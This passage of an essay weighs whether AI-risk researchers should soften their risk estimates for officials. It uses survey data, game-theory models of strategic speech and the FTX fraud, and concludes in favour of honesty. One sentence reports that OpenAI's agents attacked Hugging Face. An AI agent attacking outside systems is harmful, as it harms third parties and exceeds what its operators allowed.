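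The experiment also has an ethical problem, because an expert who told officials "10%" while believing 30% would be deceiving them. The organisers could avoid this by recruiting experts with similar credentials who sincerely hold different estimates, and letting each give their own. To test silence, they could ask one expert to state her estimate in half of her meetings and to say openly in the other half that she was withholding it. She would be honest in every meeting and would learn whether withholding the number had helped her.

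## What softening does to surveys and pooled expert estimates

Officials rarely rely on one expert. Their staff may look up a survey, or ask ten researchers and average the answers, so a researcher who softens her estimate also misinforms people who can't ask her what she meant.

### How softening changes an average

Suppose 60% of researchers believe the risk is 10% and the other 40% believe it is 30%. Half of those who believe it is 30% tell everyone that it is 10%.

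| | What researchers believe | What they say |
|---|---|---|
| Share at 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Share at 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Mean | 18% | 14% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation (spread) | 9.8 points | 8.0 points |

The mean falls by four percentage points, and researchers seem to agree more than they do. The median doesn't change, because most researchers say 10% whether or not anyone softens their estimate. If a newspaper printed only the median, readers couldn't tell that a fifth of the researchers had understated their views.

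A reader who knows how many people soften their estimates can correct the mean. Of every 80 people who say "10%", 60 mean it and 20 believe 30%, so their average belief is 15%. If the reader counts each "10%" as 15%, the mean returns to 18%. But the reader can't tell who is sincere, so the honest researchers' answers are also counted as 15%. Insisting that they mean 10% wouldn't help, because a softener could say the same.

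A reader who doesn't know how many people soften can't make this correction. If nobody who believes 30% softens, the true mean is 14%. If half of them do, it is 18%, and if three-quarters do, it is 26%. If four-fifths do, every researcher believes 30%. The survey answers are the same in all four cases, so even assuming nobody exaggerates, the reader learns only that the true mean is at least 14%.

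Refusing to answer also distorts the average. If half of the researchers whose estimate is 30% refuse to answer instead of saying "10%", the mean of the remaining answers is 15%. In this example, refusing lowers the average three-quarters as much as lying does, though it is much easier to defend and most of the honesty codes allow it.

One person who softens her estimate barely changes a survey's result. In a survey of 1,000 researchers, one who says 10% instead of 30% lowers the mean by 0.02 percentage points. If 200 researchers do this, each can truthfully tell herself that her answer hardly matters, but together they lower the mean by 4 points.

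### Cheap talk and reputation

Economists have studied what happens when listeners know that a speaker has a reason to shade the truth. The standard account is the cheap-talk model in Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

In its simplest version, a speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, and the listener considers every value equally likely. The listener wants his action to match the true number, but the speaker wants it to match that number plus a bias, *b*, which the listener knows. Each loses the square of the distance between the listener's action and the action they wanted.

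Let the number be the risk from AI, and let *b* be 0.1, so that a campaigner wants an official to act as though the risk were 10 points higher than it is. If he believed whatever she said, she would add 10 points. He would expect this and subtract 10, so she would add more. Exact figures soon mean nothing, and only rough messages survive. The number of distinct messages, *N*, that she can credibly send has to satisfy:

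2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

Two messages give 0.4, which is small enough, but three give 1.2. So she can tell him only that the risk is "low" or "high". The cut-off is 30%. After "low" he acts on 15%, the middle of the range from 0 to 30%, and after "high" he acts on 65%. When the true risk is exactly 30%, she would like him to act on 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. For a lobbyist who wants the official to act as though the risk were 10 points lower, the cut-off is 70%.

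The campaigner gains nothing from her bias, because the official allows for it and is right on average. But his estimate is typically off by about 18 points, and an honest answer would have reduced that error to zero. She too would do better if she could bind herself to tell the truth.

Crawford and Sobel's model fits a meeting between a lobbyist and an official who know each other's aims, but it is a poor fit for the researcher whose real estimate is 30%. She relies on the official not knowing that she understates her estimate. She also wants him to worry more, so under the model she would exaggerate the risk. Instead, she says "10%" because she doesn't want him to think she is a crank.

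Stephen Morris analysed this motive in *Political Correctness* (2001). In his model, an adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, so she has no selfish reason to lie. But some other advisers are biased, and she doesn't want the decision-maker to mistake her for one of them, because she hopes to advise him again.

Suppose a fifth of AI experts are alarmists who say "30%" whatever they know. The rest answer honestly and, as before, 60% of them say "10%" and 40% say "30%". Out of 100 experts, 20 alarmists and 32 honest people say "30%", so an official who hears that answer should think there is a 38% chance (20 in 52) that the expert is an alarmist. An expert who says "10%" can't be one. If half of the honest people at 30% switch to "10%" to avoid suspicion, the chance rises to 56% (20 in 36). Each researcher who softens therefore gives the others more reason to fear being taken for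 an alarmist if they say "30%".

Morris showed that an adviser who cares enough about her reputation conveys no information at all. This is a serious problem for a plan to save credibility for later. The official she advises trusts her because she never says anything an alarmist would say, but he would have heard the same reassuring answer whatever she believed.

Experts also want to look well informed. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied this in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). If an audience takes forecasts at face value, forecasters who want to seem competent shade them towards what the audience already expects. If the audience understands that they do this, the forecasts become vague instead of biased. But in a winner-take-all contest, forecasters exaggerate how much they differ from everyone else. So a researcher has a reason to move their AI risk estimate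 towards 10% when hoping to join a government panel, or to say 90% when trying to stand out on a podcast.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputational model, the audience eventually sees what happened and judges the forecasters accordingly. Nobody will be able to judge forecasts of human extinction this way, so the audience can judge a researcher only by whether her figure sounds sensible. This presumably makes her more inclined to give the figure the audience expects.

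Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how such pressure can silence a whole community. He calls misrepresenting what one wants under social pressure "preference falsification", and he argues that people misrepresent what they know for the same reason. Suppose a department has ten worried researchers. One will speak up alone, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. A second department is the same except that the researcher who needed one colleague to speak first now needs two, so only one researcher ever speaks. An outsider would think the second department far calmer than the first, although all ten researchers in each are worried.

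Events in September 2026 looked a little like the first department. Coxon resigned, Hubinger agreed with him within hours, and other employees of AI companies followed. International Business Times reported Coxon's remark that executives express fear only in private. If the remark is accurate, that is also preference falsification. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so some of these people may have been newly worried.

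I think Morris's model comes closest to the researcher's position in a private meeting, because it explains why someone who shares the official's aims would still mislead him. Kuran's account better explains why many people might do so at once.

### Herding

Estimates can also converge without anyone hiding anything. Suppose each researcher in the example reports the midpoint between their own view and the group's true mean of 18%. Those at 10% report 14%, and those at 30% report 24%. The mean is still 18%, but the standard deviation halves, from 9.8 points to 4.9. If they average their latest figures with the mean again, they reach 16% and 21%, and a third round brings them to 17% and 19.5%. A reader would see experts coming to agree, although nobody had learned anything new about AI.

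The false consensus also makes the average look too reliable. A statistician who didn't know about the herding would treat the mean from 100 of these researchers as if it came from 400 independent ones.

Herding and softening make each other worse. Researchers who defer to their colleagues can see only what those colleagues say, and in the example the stated mean is 14%. If everybody sincerely moves halfway towards 14%, those at 10% move to 12% and those at 30% to 22%. The group's mean is then 16%, two points lower than before, although every member reports honestly. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suspected that something like this happens in AI safety, where people with less expertise tend to defer to what they take to be the expert consensus, which may already reflect what experts are willing to say in public.

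Published figures also reach people through chatbots. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the researchers, that range was 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation was five times as large. Answers from models released after early March 2026 varied less than those from older models.

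Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, because 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. An aide who asks three chatbots and gets about 10% each time might think she has checked the figure with three sources. If the published estimates were softened, all three answers repeat the same softened opinion.

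But human experts haven't converged in this way, at least when someone asks them carefully. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The participants competed in teams for money prizes, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, discussion didn't change minds on either side. The specialists still expected more disasters than the superforecasters in most categories. Strong herding across the two groups would have narrowed that gap, although people may still have herded within their own group.

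### What surveys and forecasting panels have found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest regular survey on the subject, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It conducted the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

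Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,489 answers had a mean of 18.2%. Of the researchers, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. On the most general version, the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean and median match the true values in the example above, but the survey answers are much more spread out.

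Nine in ten people didn't reply, so the results would be too high if worried researchers were much more likely to take part. Paul Christiano worked through this possibility for the 2023 round in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). About 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If they were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be about 20%. The same assumption would reduce the latest figure from 51% of respondents to about 26% of the field.

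AI Impacts thinks the real bias is much smaller. Its *FAQ* explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who began the survey reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI are unlikely to have taken the survey out of strong concern about extinction, yet they gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

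But the missing people may matter more than these checks suggest. AI Impacts recruits through published papers, and the leading AI companies have been publishing less, so their staff are probably under-represented. Those staff also have the strongest commercial reasons to soften or exaggerate their estimates.

The form of a question can change people's estimates far more than any softening in the example. In another study, researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". One group's estimates of extinction risk fell almost a millionfold. AI Impacts knows of only one study that found this and doubts that people who say "5%" mean something minuscule. But the result is a reason for caution about blaming a low survey figure on dishonesty.

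*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the May and June 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by then.

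The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger from AI to work together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives estimates of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptical one.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline in the general version | Median 10%, mean 18% |
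| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | Median 10% |
| Worried participants in the collaboration | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants | The same | 0.12% |

A speaker can truthfully quote "2%" from this table to reassure an official, or "20%" to alarm him. Even careful organisations mix up such figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts its experts' 2% by 2050 with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it calls his estimate of human extinction. But Amodei's figure covered more than extinction, so part of the contrast comes from the wording.

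Surveys about policy are also hard to compare. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers may have changed their minds or become more willing to say what they already thought, but the two surveys also asked different questions.

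### Whether people give higher estimates anonymously

If fear of looking strange makes people soften their estimates, they should give higher ones anonymously. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed 44 people who studied the long-term effects of AI. Asked how likely it was that the future would go drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what people intended, they gave a median estimate of 30% and a mean of 40%. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared these answers with about 15 earlier estimates, mostly from named individuals, and found that only about three of the earlier ones were higher.

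After two discussions with people they thought would find high probabilities off-putting, another commenter noticed that they had given unusually low figures for the arrival of transformative AI. "I didn't do it on purpose," they wrote. If people can soften their estimates without noticing, asking researchers whether they do it won't reveal how common it is.

But the anonymity explanation is hard to reconcile with three earlier surveys, which were also anonymous but produced lower figures than Bensinger's. One of the three surveyed 75 people about existential catastrophe from AI and had a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23%, even though its definition covered more kinds of disaster than Bensinger's.

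Differences between the two surveys probably account for much of this. About 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the survey of 75, and the MIRI staff gave a mean estimate of 80%. The survey of 75 made people choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. So we can't isolate the effect of anonymity from these results.

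Bensinger suggested another reason why public estimates might be low. Someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a prophet of doom, so optimists may be more willing to publish a number. This can bias the pool even if nobody misreports their estimate, as with the researchers who stay silent in the example.

By September 2026 the bias may have run the other way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects named estimates from that month, including Hubinger's and Irving's. Another, reportedly from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, is 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. All the collected estimates are at or above the median in the AI Impacts survey. Reporters were looking for alarmed insiders, and a researcher who put the risk at 1% had little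 chance of making the news.

AI Impacts could settle the question by telling a random half of its respondents that it will publish their answers under their names, then comparing the two halves. If answers are as spread out as in 2023, about 520 people in each half would be enough to reliably detect a four-point difference, and the latest survey had more respondents than that. Some people would drop out if told they would be named, so the organisers would have to count them too.

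### Ways to get sincere answers

No survey method can turn guesses about extinction into measurements. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues, much as Gold and Shendruk do, that no validated model supports these probabilities. AI Impacts replies that sincere guesses are still informative, because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried. A survey can disprove that claim even if its risk estimates are wrong, but only if respondents say what they think.

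Anonymity is the simplest remedy. It removes the motive in Morris's model, since an official can't mistake an unnamed respondent for an alarmist, but it doesn't prevent herding. In a Delphi study, experts rate risks anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used three such rounds with 272 experts, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the method limits pressure to conform. It probably does, but experts who see the majority view can still move towards it. Publishing the answers from every round would let readers judge how much of the agreement existed at the start.

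If staff at a small company don't trust a promise of anonymity, a pollster can ask everyone to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answer truthfully whether they put the risk at 25% or more. Nobody can then tell whether a particular person said "yes" because of the coin. But if 63% say "yes", about 50 points come from people who tossed heads and the other 13 from the half who tossed tails. Since 13 is 26% of 50, about 26% of the staff put the risk at 25% or more.

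#### Scoring rules

Weather forecasters have a reason to be sincere because other people can score them. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 30% and says "10%" expects an extra penalty of 0.04. For extinction this incentive vanishes, since nobody will collect the penalty if the worst happens. A researcher with credence *p* who states *q* pays *q*² if humanity survives and nothing otherwise, so her expected penalty is:

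(1 − *p*)*q*²

This is lowest when *q* is zero, whatever she believes. The rule would reward her for saying that there is no risk at all.

Bets have a similar flaw, though a worried person can ask for her money in advance, as Yudkowsky did in a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Suppose a researcher receives $100 now and promises to pay back $200 in ten years if people are still around. At 7% interest, $100 nearly doubles in ten years, so she might accept simply because she wants a loan.

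A more promising approach is to score forecasts of smaller disasters. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that "set a deadline and wait" is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die, but that we can observe smaller losses of money or life. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. Forecasters will therefore get some feedback within a few years, and an official could then give more weight to those who did well.

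But someone who forecasts accidents accurately and sincerely can still be wrong about extinction, or soften her estimate of it. The worried and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their estimates closer together. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

#### Asking people to predict one another

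A survey can also score people's predictions against other respondents' answers instead of against events. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its experts what share of the panel will say, in 2030, that AI progress was rapid. It can check those predictions even if people never agree on what counts as rapid. But they are easy to mistake for the experts' own probabilities. *Introducing LEAP* reported them that way, and the institute corrected the wording after a complaint. An expert who expects her colleagues to soften their answers would predict the softened answers.

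Drazen Prelec found a way to use such predictions to reward sincerity. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), each person gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Part of her score depends on how accurate her predictions are. The other part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

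Prelec's method relies on people taking their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose researchers who believe 10% predict that a quarter of respondents will say "30%", while those who believe 30% predict 45%. If everyone is sincere, 40% say "30%", but the geometric mean of the predictions is only about 32%. So "30%" scores about +0.23 and "10%" scores about −0.10. A researcher who believes 30% can expect "30%" to score better, because she thinks other people underestimate how many share her view. Prelec proved that, under certain assumptions and in a large group, honesty gives each person the best expected score if everyone else is honest.

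That last condition is a problem here. If half of the researchers who believe 30% say "10%", and nobody has allowed for this in their predictions, then only 20% say "30%". The score for "30%" falls to about −0.46, while "10%" earns about +0.19, so people are penalized for telling the truth. Prelec's serum might help keep an honest group honest, but it can't be relied on to make a group honest when softening is already common. A survey prize of a few dollars is also unlikely to change the mind of someone worried about her career.

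#### Asking for two figures

Most surveys ask for one probability without specifying whether it should be the respondent's personal impression or her all-things-considered estimate. Some people will give one and some the other, as Hinton's two figures suggest. A commenter on Bensinger's survey proposed asking for both, and predicted that the all-things-considered estimates would be closer together.

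In the herding example, a reader would then see the personal impressions of 10% and 30% next to the adjusted estimates of 14% and 24%, and could tell that people had halved the gap by deferring to one another.

A second figure also lets a nervous respondent seem moderate without lying. If she puts the risk at 30% but would act on 20% out of respect for her colleagues' judgment, she can report both numbers instead of pretending to believe 10%. She could still lie about both, but an anonymous survey could make that less tempting by asking: "What would you estimate from the arguments alone? What would you estimate after allowing for other people's views? What do you usually say when an official asks?"

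## Whether good consequences can justify softening, and what FTX changed

A researcher who thinks the risk is 30% but tells officials it is 10% may admit this in an anonymous survey without feeling guilty, because she thinks understating the risk saves lives. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have to take that defence seriously. Many effective altruists became much more suspicious of it after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

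### The argument from lives saved

Suppose a law on AI would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people in the world, passing it would save 80 million lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). If a woman falsely told one official that her risk estimate was 10%, and this made the law a tenth of a percentage point more likely to pass, the lie would save 80,000 lives in expectation while misleading one man about her opinion.

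Most people would lie to a murderer to save a single friend, so it seems odd to refuse to understate an AI risk estimate when doing so could save many more people. The argument is stronger for saying "at least 5%" or using a vague phrase, if those are less bad than lying.

Critics call this reasoning naive consequentialism, which means breaking ordinary moral rules whenever one estimates that the result will be better. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* gives the example of a doctor who kills a patient so that her organs can save two others. A utilitarian will reply that such a doctor would endanger everyone's trust in medicine and do far more harm than good. The post objects to using the label to end an argument. Calling the researcher naive doesn't show that her calculation is wrong, so her critics have to say what she left out.

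### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019, and its valuation reached $32 billion. Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, secretly received FTX customers' money. When FTX collapsed, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. The appeals court found that he had reassured customers, investors and regulators while using FTX as his "personal piggy bank".

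Bankman-Fried had close ties to effective altruism. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement, had encouraged him to make as much money as possible to give away. Bankman-Fried sat on the American board of the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2019, and MacAskill later became an unpaid adviser to his charitable fund. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarianism could support rules against lying and stealing.

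Within days of FTX's collapse, MacAskill (2022) wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that if the reports of fraud were true, those responsible had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. He said that clear-thinking effective altruists should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and added, "If you think that you're the exception, you're duping yourself." He had thought harmful uses of the movement's ideas were a speculative and unlikely risk, but now thought he had probably been wrong.

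One of the earlier warnings he linked to was Holden Karnofsky's essay "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous". Karnofsky argued that effective altruists try to maximise something they can't reliably define or measure, and that this goes badly unless they temper it with moderation and ordinary decency. He had been fairly reassured that most of them did. After FTX, Karnofsky said he would make that part of the essay much less reassuring, and that he wanted to write a detailed case against "hard-core utilitarianism".

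Sarah Constantin (2017) had warned about dishonesty in effective altruism in *EA Has A Lying Problem*, almost six years before FTX collapsed. One of her examples was a pledge to give away 10% of one's income for life. Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had written that people should use whichever interpretation of the pledge "produces the best outcome". He compared it to marriage vows, which people sometimes break when a marriage becomes too harmful. Constantin thought words should keep their plain meaning, however useful another reading might be.

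She argued that the case for sacrificing honesty to help the movement grow "would work just as well if EA did no good at all". Many effective altruists thought she had been unfair, partly because others in the movement had challenged her examples when they happened. In *Response to criticism* she praised how directly her critics had engaged with her arguments. But her objection to that case also applies to AI risk, because the researcher's sum would justify softening even for someone whose favourite law would do nothing, as long as they sincerely believed it would save millions.

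MacAskill doubts that consequentialist calculation explains the FTX fraud, which he thinks makes no sense as a calculated decision. He mainly blames hubris, according to *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*, a summary of a 2024 podcast. The summary's writer disagrees, and concludes that the beliefs behind FTX are dangerous and that the community should learn to reject them. Ellison's testimony favours the writer's view, but someone can hold a theory that permits lying and still commit fraud out of panic or pride.

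A commenter on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) claimed that effective altruists had committed over 10% of the largest financial frauds in history despite making up about a millionth of the world's population. We can learn little from this about how often effective altruists deceive people, because FTX was so large that it alone can account for most of that share.

### Honesty as a policy

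Someone can accept that only results matter and still refuse to calculate the results of each lie separately. Hoffman's *Taking integrity literally* quotes a rule Paul Christiano proposed for this purpose. When Christiano considers an action, he pretends that choosing it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it.

Under this rule, the researcher has to treat understating her estimate as if she had announced that she was doing it. Saying "10%" would then gain her nothing, and the official would also wonder what else she had adjusted.

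She might object that he will never find out. Christiano's answer is that people react more strongly to cheating that is hard to detect. If they catch one kind of cheat half the time and another only 5% of the time, they need a penalty ten times as large to deter the second equally well:

50% × 1 = 5% × 10

They also see fewer examples of well-hidden cheating, so they learn more about a person's character from each one. A small chance of discovery is therefore less comforting than it looks. But the penalty won't always grow by exactly as much as the chance shrinks, and a researcher with a lie that is unusually hard to detect could still expect to benefit.

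Christiano doesn't treat honesty as absolute. He says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself reveal a secret. A researcher could try to use this exception, since "I'd rather not say" might tell the official that her number is high. But Christiano also wants to be someone others are predictably glad to have dealt with, and an official who had relied on her figure in a vote would be unlikely to be glad. The rule doesn't favour a literally true answer like "at least 5%" either, because Christiano thinks an ally bound only by the literal content of their word is barely more useful than one with no scruples.

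Other consequentialists doubt that a calculated policy of honesty earns enough trust. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that we more easily trust a person who abhors lying than one who is protecting a reputation. An official may reasonably worry that someone who is honest because it is useful will stop when the stakes get high enough. The post therefore recommends that consequentialists come to treat some actions as off limits, because people with such limits can cooperate more easily. A researcher with such limits also doesn't have to decide before every meeting whether to make an exception.

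### Why the best-looking answer disappoints

The argument from lives saved also requires her to know which answer works best, and choosing among answers makes her overconfident. Suppose she considers five answers, "30%" and four softened ones, that would all work equally well. She judges each by instinct, with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit, and chooses the one that seems best. The highest of five such errors averages 1.16 units, so on average she overrates her choice by that much.

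Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. The problem gets worse as she considers more phrasings.

| Equally good answers considered | How much better the apparent best looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If one standard deviation equals 5 percentage points in the chance that the official supports the law, she will think she has raised that chance by almost 6 points when she hasn't raised it at all. Because four of the five answers are softened, a softened one will look best 80% of the time by luck alone.

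Some answers really are better than others, of course. If the real differences between answers have a standard deviation of *t*, and her errors have one of *s*, then with normally distributed values:

expected real advantage = apparent advantage × *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

When her errors are twice as large as the real differences, the fraction is one fifth, so an answer that looks 10 points better than average is probably only about 2 points better. She might have thought a lie was justified for 10 points but not for 2.

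The winner's curse doesn't favour honesty by itself. If she picks "30%" because it seems the most persuasive, she will overrate that too. But a lie does known harm, such as giving the official a false belief about her, and she is weighing that harm against a gain she has probably exaggerated. Her errors are also unlikely to be random, because she finds "10%" more comfortable to say and so has a motive to believe that it works.

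Campaigners can reduce the problem by testing explanations on ordinary listeners, because a group that finds one explanation works clearly better has less reason to distrust its judgement. But nobody has tested softened risk estimates on legislators, and the insiders who predicted that no parliamentarian would sign ControlAI's statement on extinction were badly wrong.

### Who pays when someone finds out

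Suppose softening makes an official 5 points more likely to support the law, but there is a 20% chance that someone exposes it. Suppose too that exposure costs 30 points of persuasion, spread across everyone who makes the same case about AI. Then:

expected change = 5 − 20% × 30 = −1 point

The softened answer loses on average, although it succeeds four times out of five. With these invented numbers, it gains on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. Experiments on negotiation suggest that a speaker loses a good deal of trust when she is exposed, but they don't show how much of the damage would spread to her colleagues.

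She may not notice the loss, because other people bear most of it. If only 10 of the 30 points come from her own credibility, her expected loss is 2 points, so she seems to come out 3 ahead while her colleagues can expect to lose 4. The danger also grows when many people soften their estimates. If ten researchers each run an independent 20% risk of being caught, the chance that nobody gets caught is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even when nobody finds out, softening distorts surveys and averages.

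FTX shows how widely such harm can spread. Charities that had nothing to do with the fraud found it harder to raise money. Karnofsky concluded that "effective altruism" wasn't a good name for reaching the wider public, and that the movement should put more into communities built around particular causes. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, the judge said he had made "a very bad bet about the probability of getting caught", according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*. The researcher who understates their risk estimate is also betting on not getting caught, though the bet is much smaller, and some of the reputations at risk belong to other people.

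After FTX collapsed, people were still tempted to manage what the public heard. In a comment on MacAskill's reflections, someone with 20 years' experience in a multinational company argued that effective altruists should present themselves only as Bankman-Fried's victims, because admitting that they could have done better would direct public anger at them. Another reader replied that outsiders wouldn't believe effective altruists were only victims when they had an interest in saying so, and that the movement would look guiltier the longer it protested without credible evidence.

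MacAskill said little in public for more than a year. His lawyers advised silence, and the firm investigating the affair for his charity feared he would influence other witnesses. These were better reasons than protecting the movement's image, but readers could not easily tell why he was silent. He later wished he could have answered some of their questions sooner.

### When the stakes are enormous

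The researcher needs her credibility to persuade the next official, and the next law may save lives too. So a defender of softening can't dismiss the damage to her reputation as mere embarrassment and lost donations, which are trivial compared with extinction. The worse or more likely extinction is, the more is at stake in both the vote she hopes to win and the votes she may lose.

Higher stakes change the answer only if they are concentrated in the present. In the example, she gains 5 points now and can expect her side to lose 6 later. Softening is therefore the better choice if today's law matters more than 1.2 times as much as everything persuasion could achieve afterwards. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years might sincerely believe that it does, and no general argument about reputation can prove them wrong.

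She has reason to be suspicious of the belief. Campaigners easily come to see their current vote as decisive, and someone convinced of the stakes can use them to justify almost anything. A calculation like the researcher's can support lying about the dangerous technology, but it can just as easily support racing to build it, as Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic felt they had to.

The murderer at the door is also a much easier case than she makes it seem. The householder knows what the murderer wants and can be almost sure that the truth would get a friend killed. The researcher is multiplying three guesses: a small change in one vote, the effect of the law, and the chance of extinction. Her 80,000 expected lives saved could easily be zero, or negative if the official discovers the lie and turns against the law. Small probabilities can still be worth acting on, as when people sensibly insure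 against unlikely fires.

### The right not to be managed

None of these replies covers the case where the lie works, nobody ever discovers it, and the law turns out to be excellent. Even then, many people would think the researcher had wronged the official.

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that a person who accepts a false promise can't possibly agree to the way the liar is treating him, because the plan depends on his not knowing about it. The official is in the same position. He may share the researcher's aim of preventing extinction, but he can't agree to her method. Kant later condemned lying even to a murderer, a conclusion few people accept, but his point about consent doesn't depend on it.

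In her 1978 book *Lying*, Sissela Bok advised liars to consider the lie from the deceived person's point of view. She thought people who lie for the public good tend to exaggerate the lie's benefits and overlook its harm to trust. Her test is whether they could defend the lie openly to reasonable people, including its would-be victims. A researcher could tell a public meeting that she starts with the facts an audience can understand, but it is hard to imagine her announcing that she gives legislators false figures to get them to vote better.

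Seana Shiffrin gives a different reason in *Speech Matters* (2014). We can't see into each other's minds, so we depend on sincere speech to learn what other people think, and lying makes speech less reliable for that purpose. Her argument applies most directly to "about 10%". Shiffrin treats lying and deceiving as distinct wrongs, so "at least 5%" needs a separate objection, such as Kant's.

The objection is especially strong in politics, because officials answer to voters, who can't judge officials' decisions if experts have secretly adjusted the information to produce them. Constantin made a similar complaint about charities that treat an ordinary donor as "a patsy rather than as a peer". She contrasted this with giving people "news they can use", as a salon does when it tells someone with curly hair that it specialises in curly cuts. The salon hopes to gain from the message, but the customer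 can use it for her own ends. A researcher can likewise campaign for a law by giving people information they can use for their own ends, which is close to what deep honesty requires.

Defenders of softening can answer that everybody threatened by AI has rights too, and that a right not to die matters more than an official's right to an accurate figure. Many philosophers who believe in rights accept that a large enough disaster can override them. But the citizens the researcher wants to protect disagree about the danger and about what the law should give up to reduce it, so she can't assume they would all authorise her to deceive their representatives. Promising to tell the official the truth once the law has passed doesn't help either. The appeals court rejected a similar defence from Bankman-Fried, holding that a fraud takes place when the deception does, even if the deceiver intends to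 repay the money later.

### How far the comparison with FTX holds

The researcher who says "It's a serious risk" is not committing a small version of FTX's $8 billion fraud. FTX took its customers' money under false pretences, and Bankman-Fried bought property with it. The official has entrusted nothing comparable to the researcher, who may gain only another meeting. A person who chooses mild words for a nervous audience is also unlikely to end up stealing.

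The FTX comparison fits better when the researcher states a false figure. Bankman-Fried reassured people who were relying on him, while he knew facts that would have alarmed them. The researcher does the same when she says "10%" to an official who is about to vote, even though she hopes to make him more worried than he was. In both cases the listener can't correct the error, and the speaker alone decides that the listener is better off with it. If MacAskill is right that hubris was the main cause, the case is more relevant to her, because she also has to trust her own judgement about when ordinary rules stop applying.

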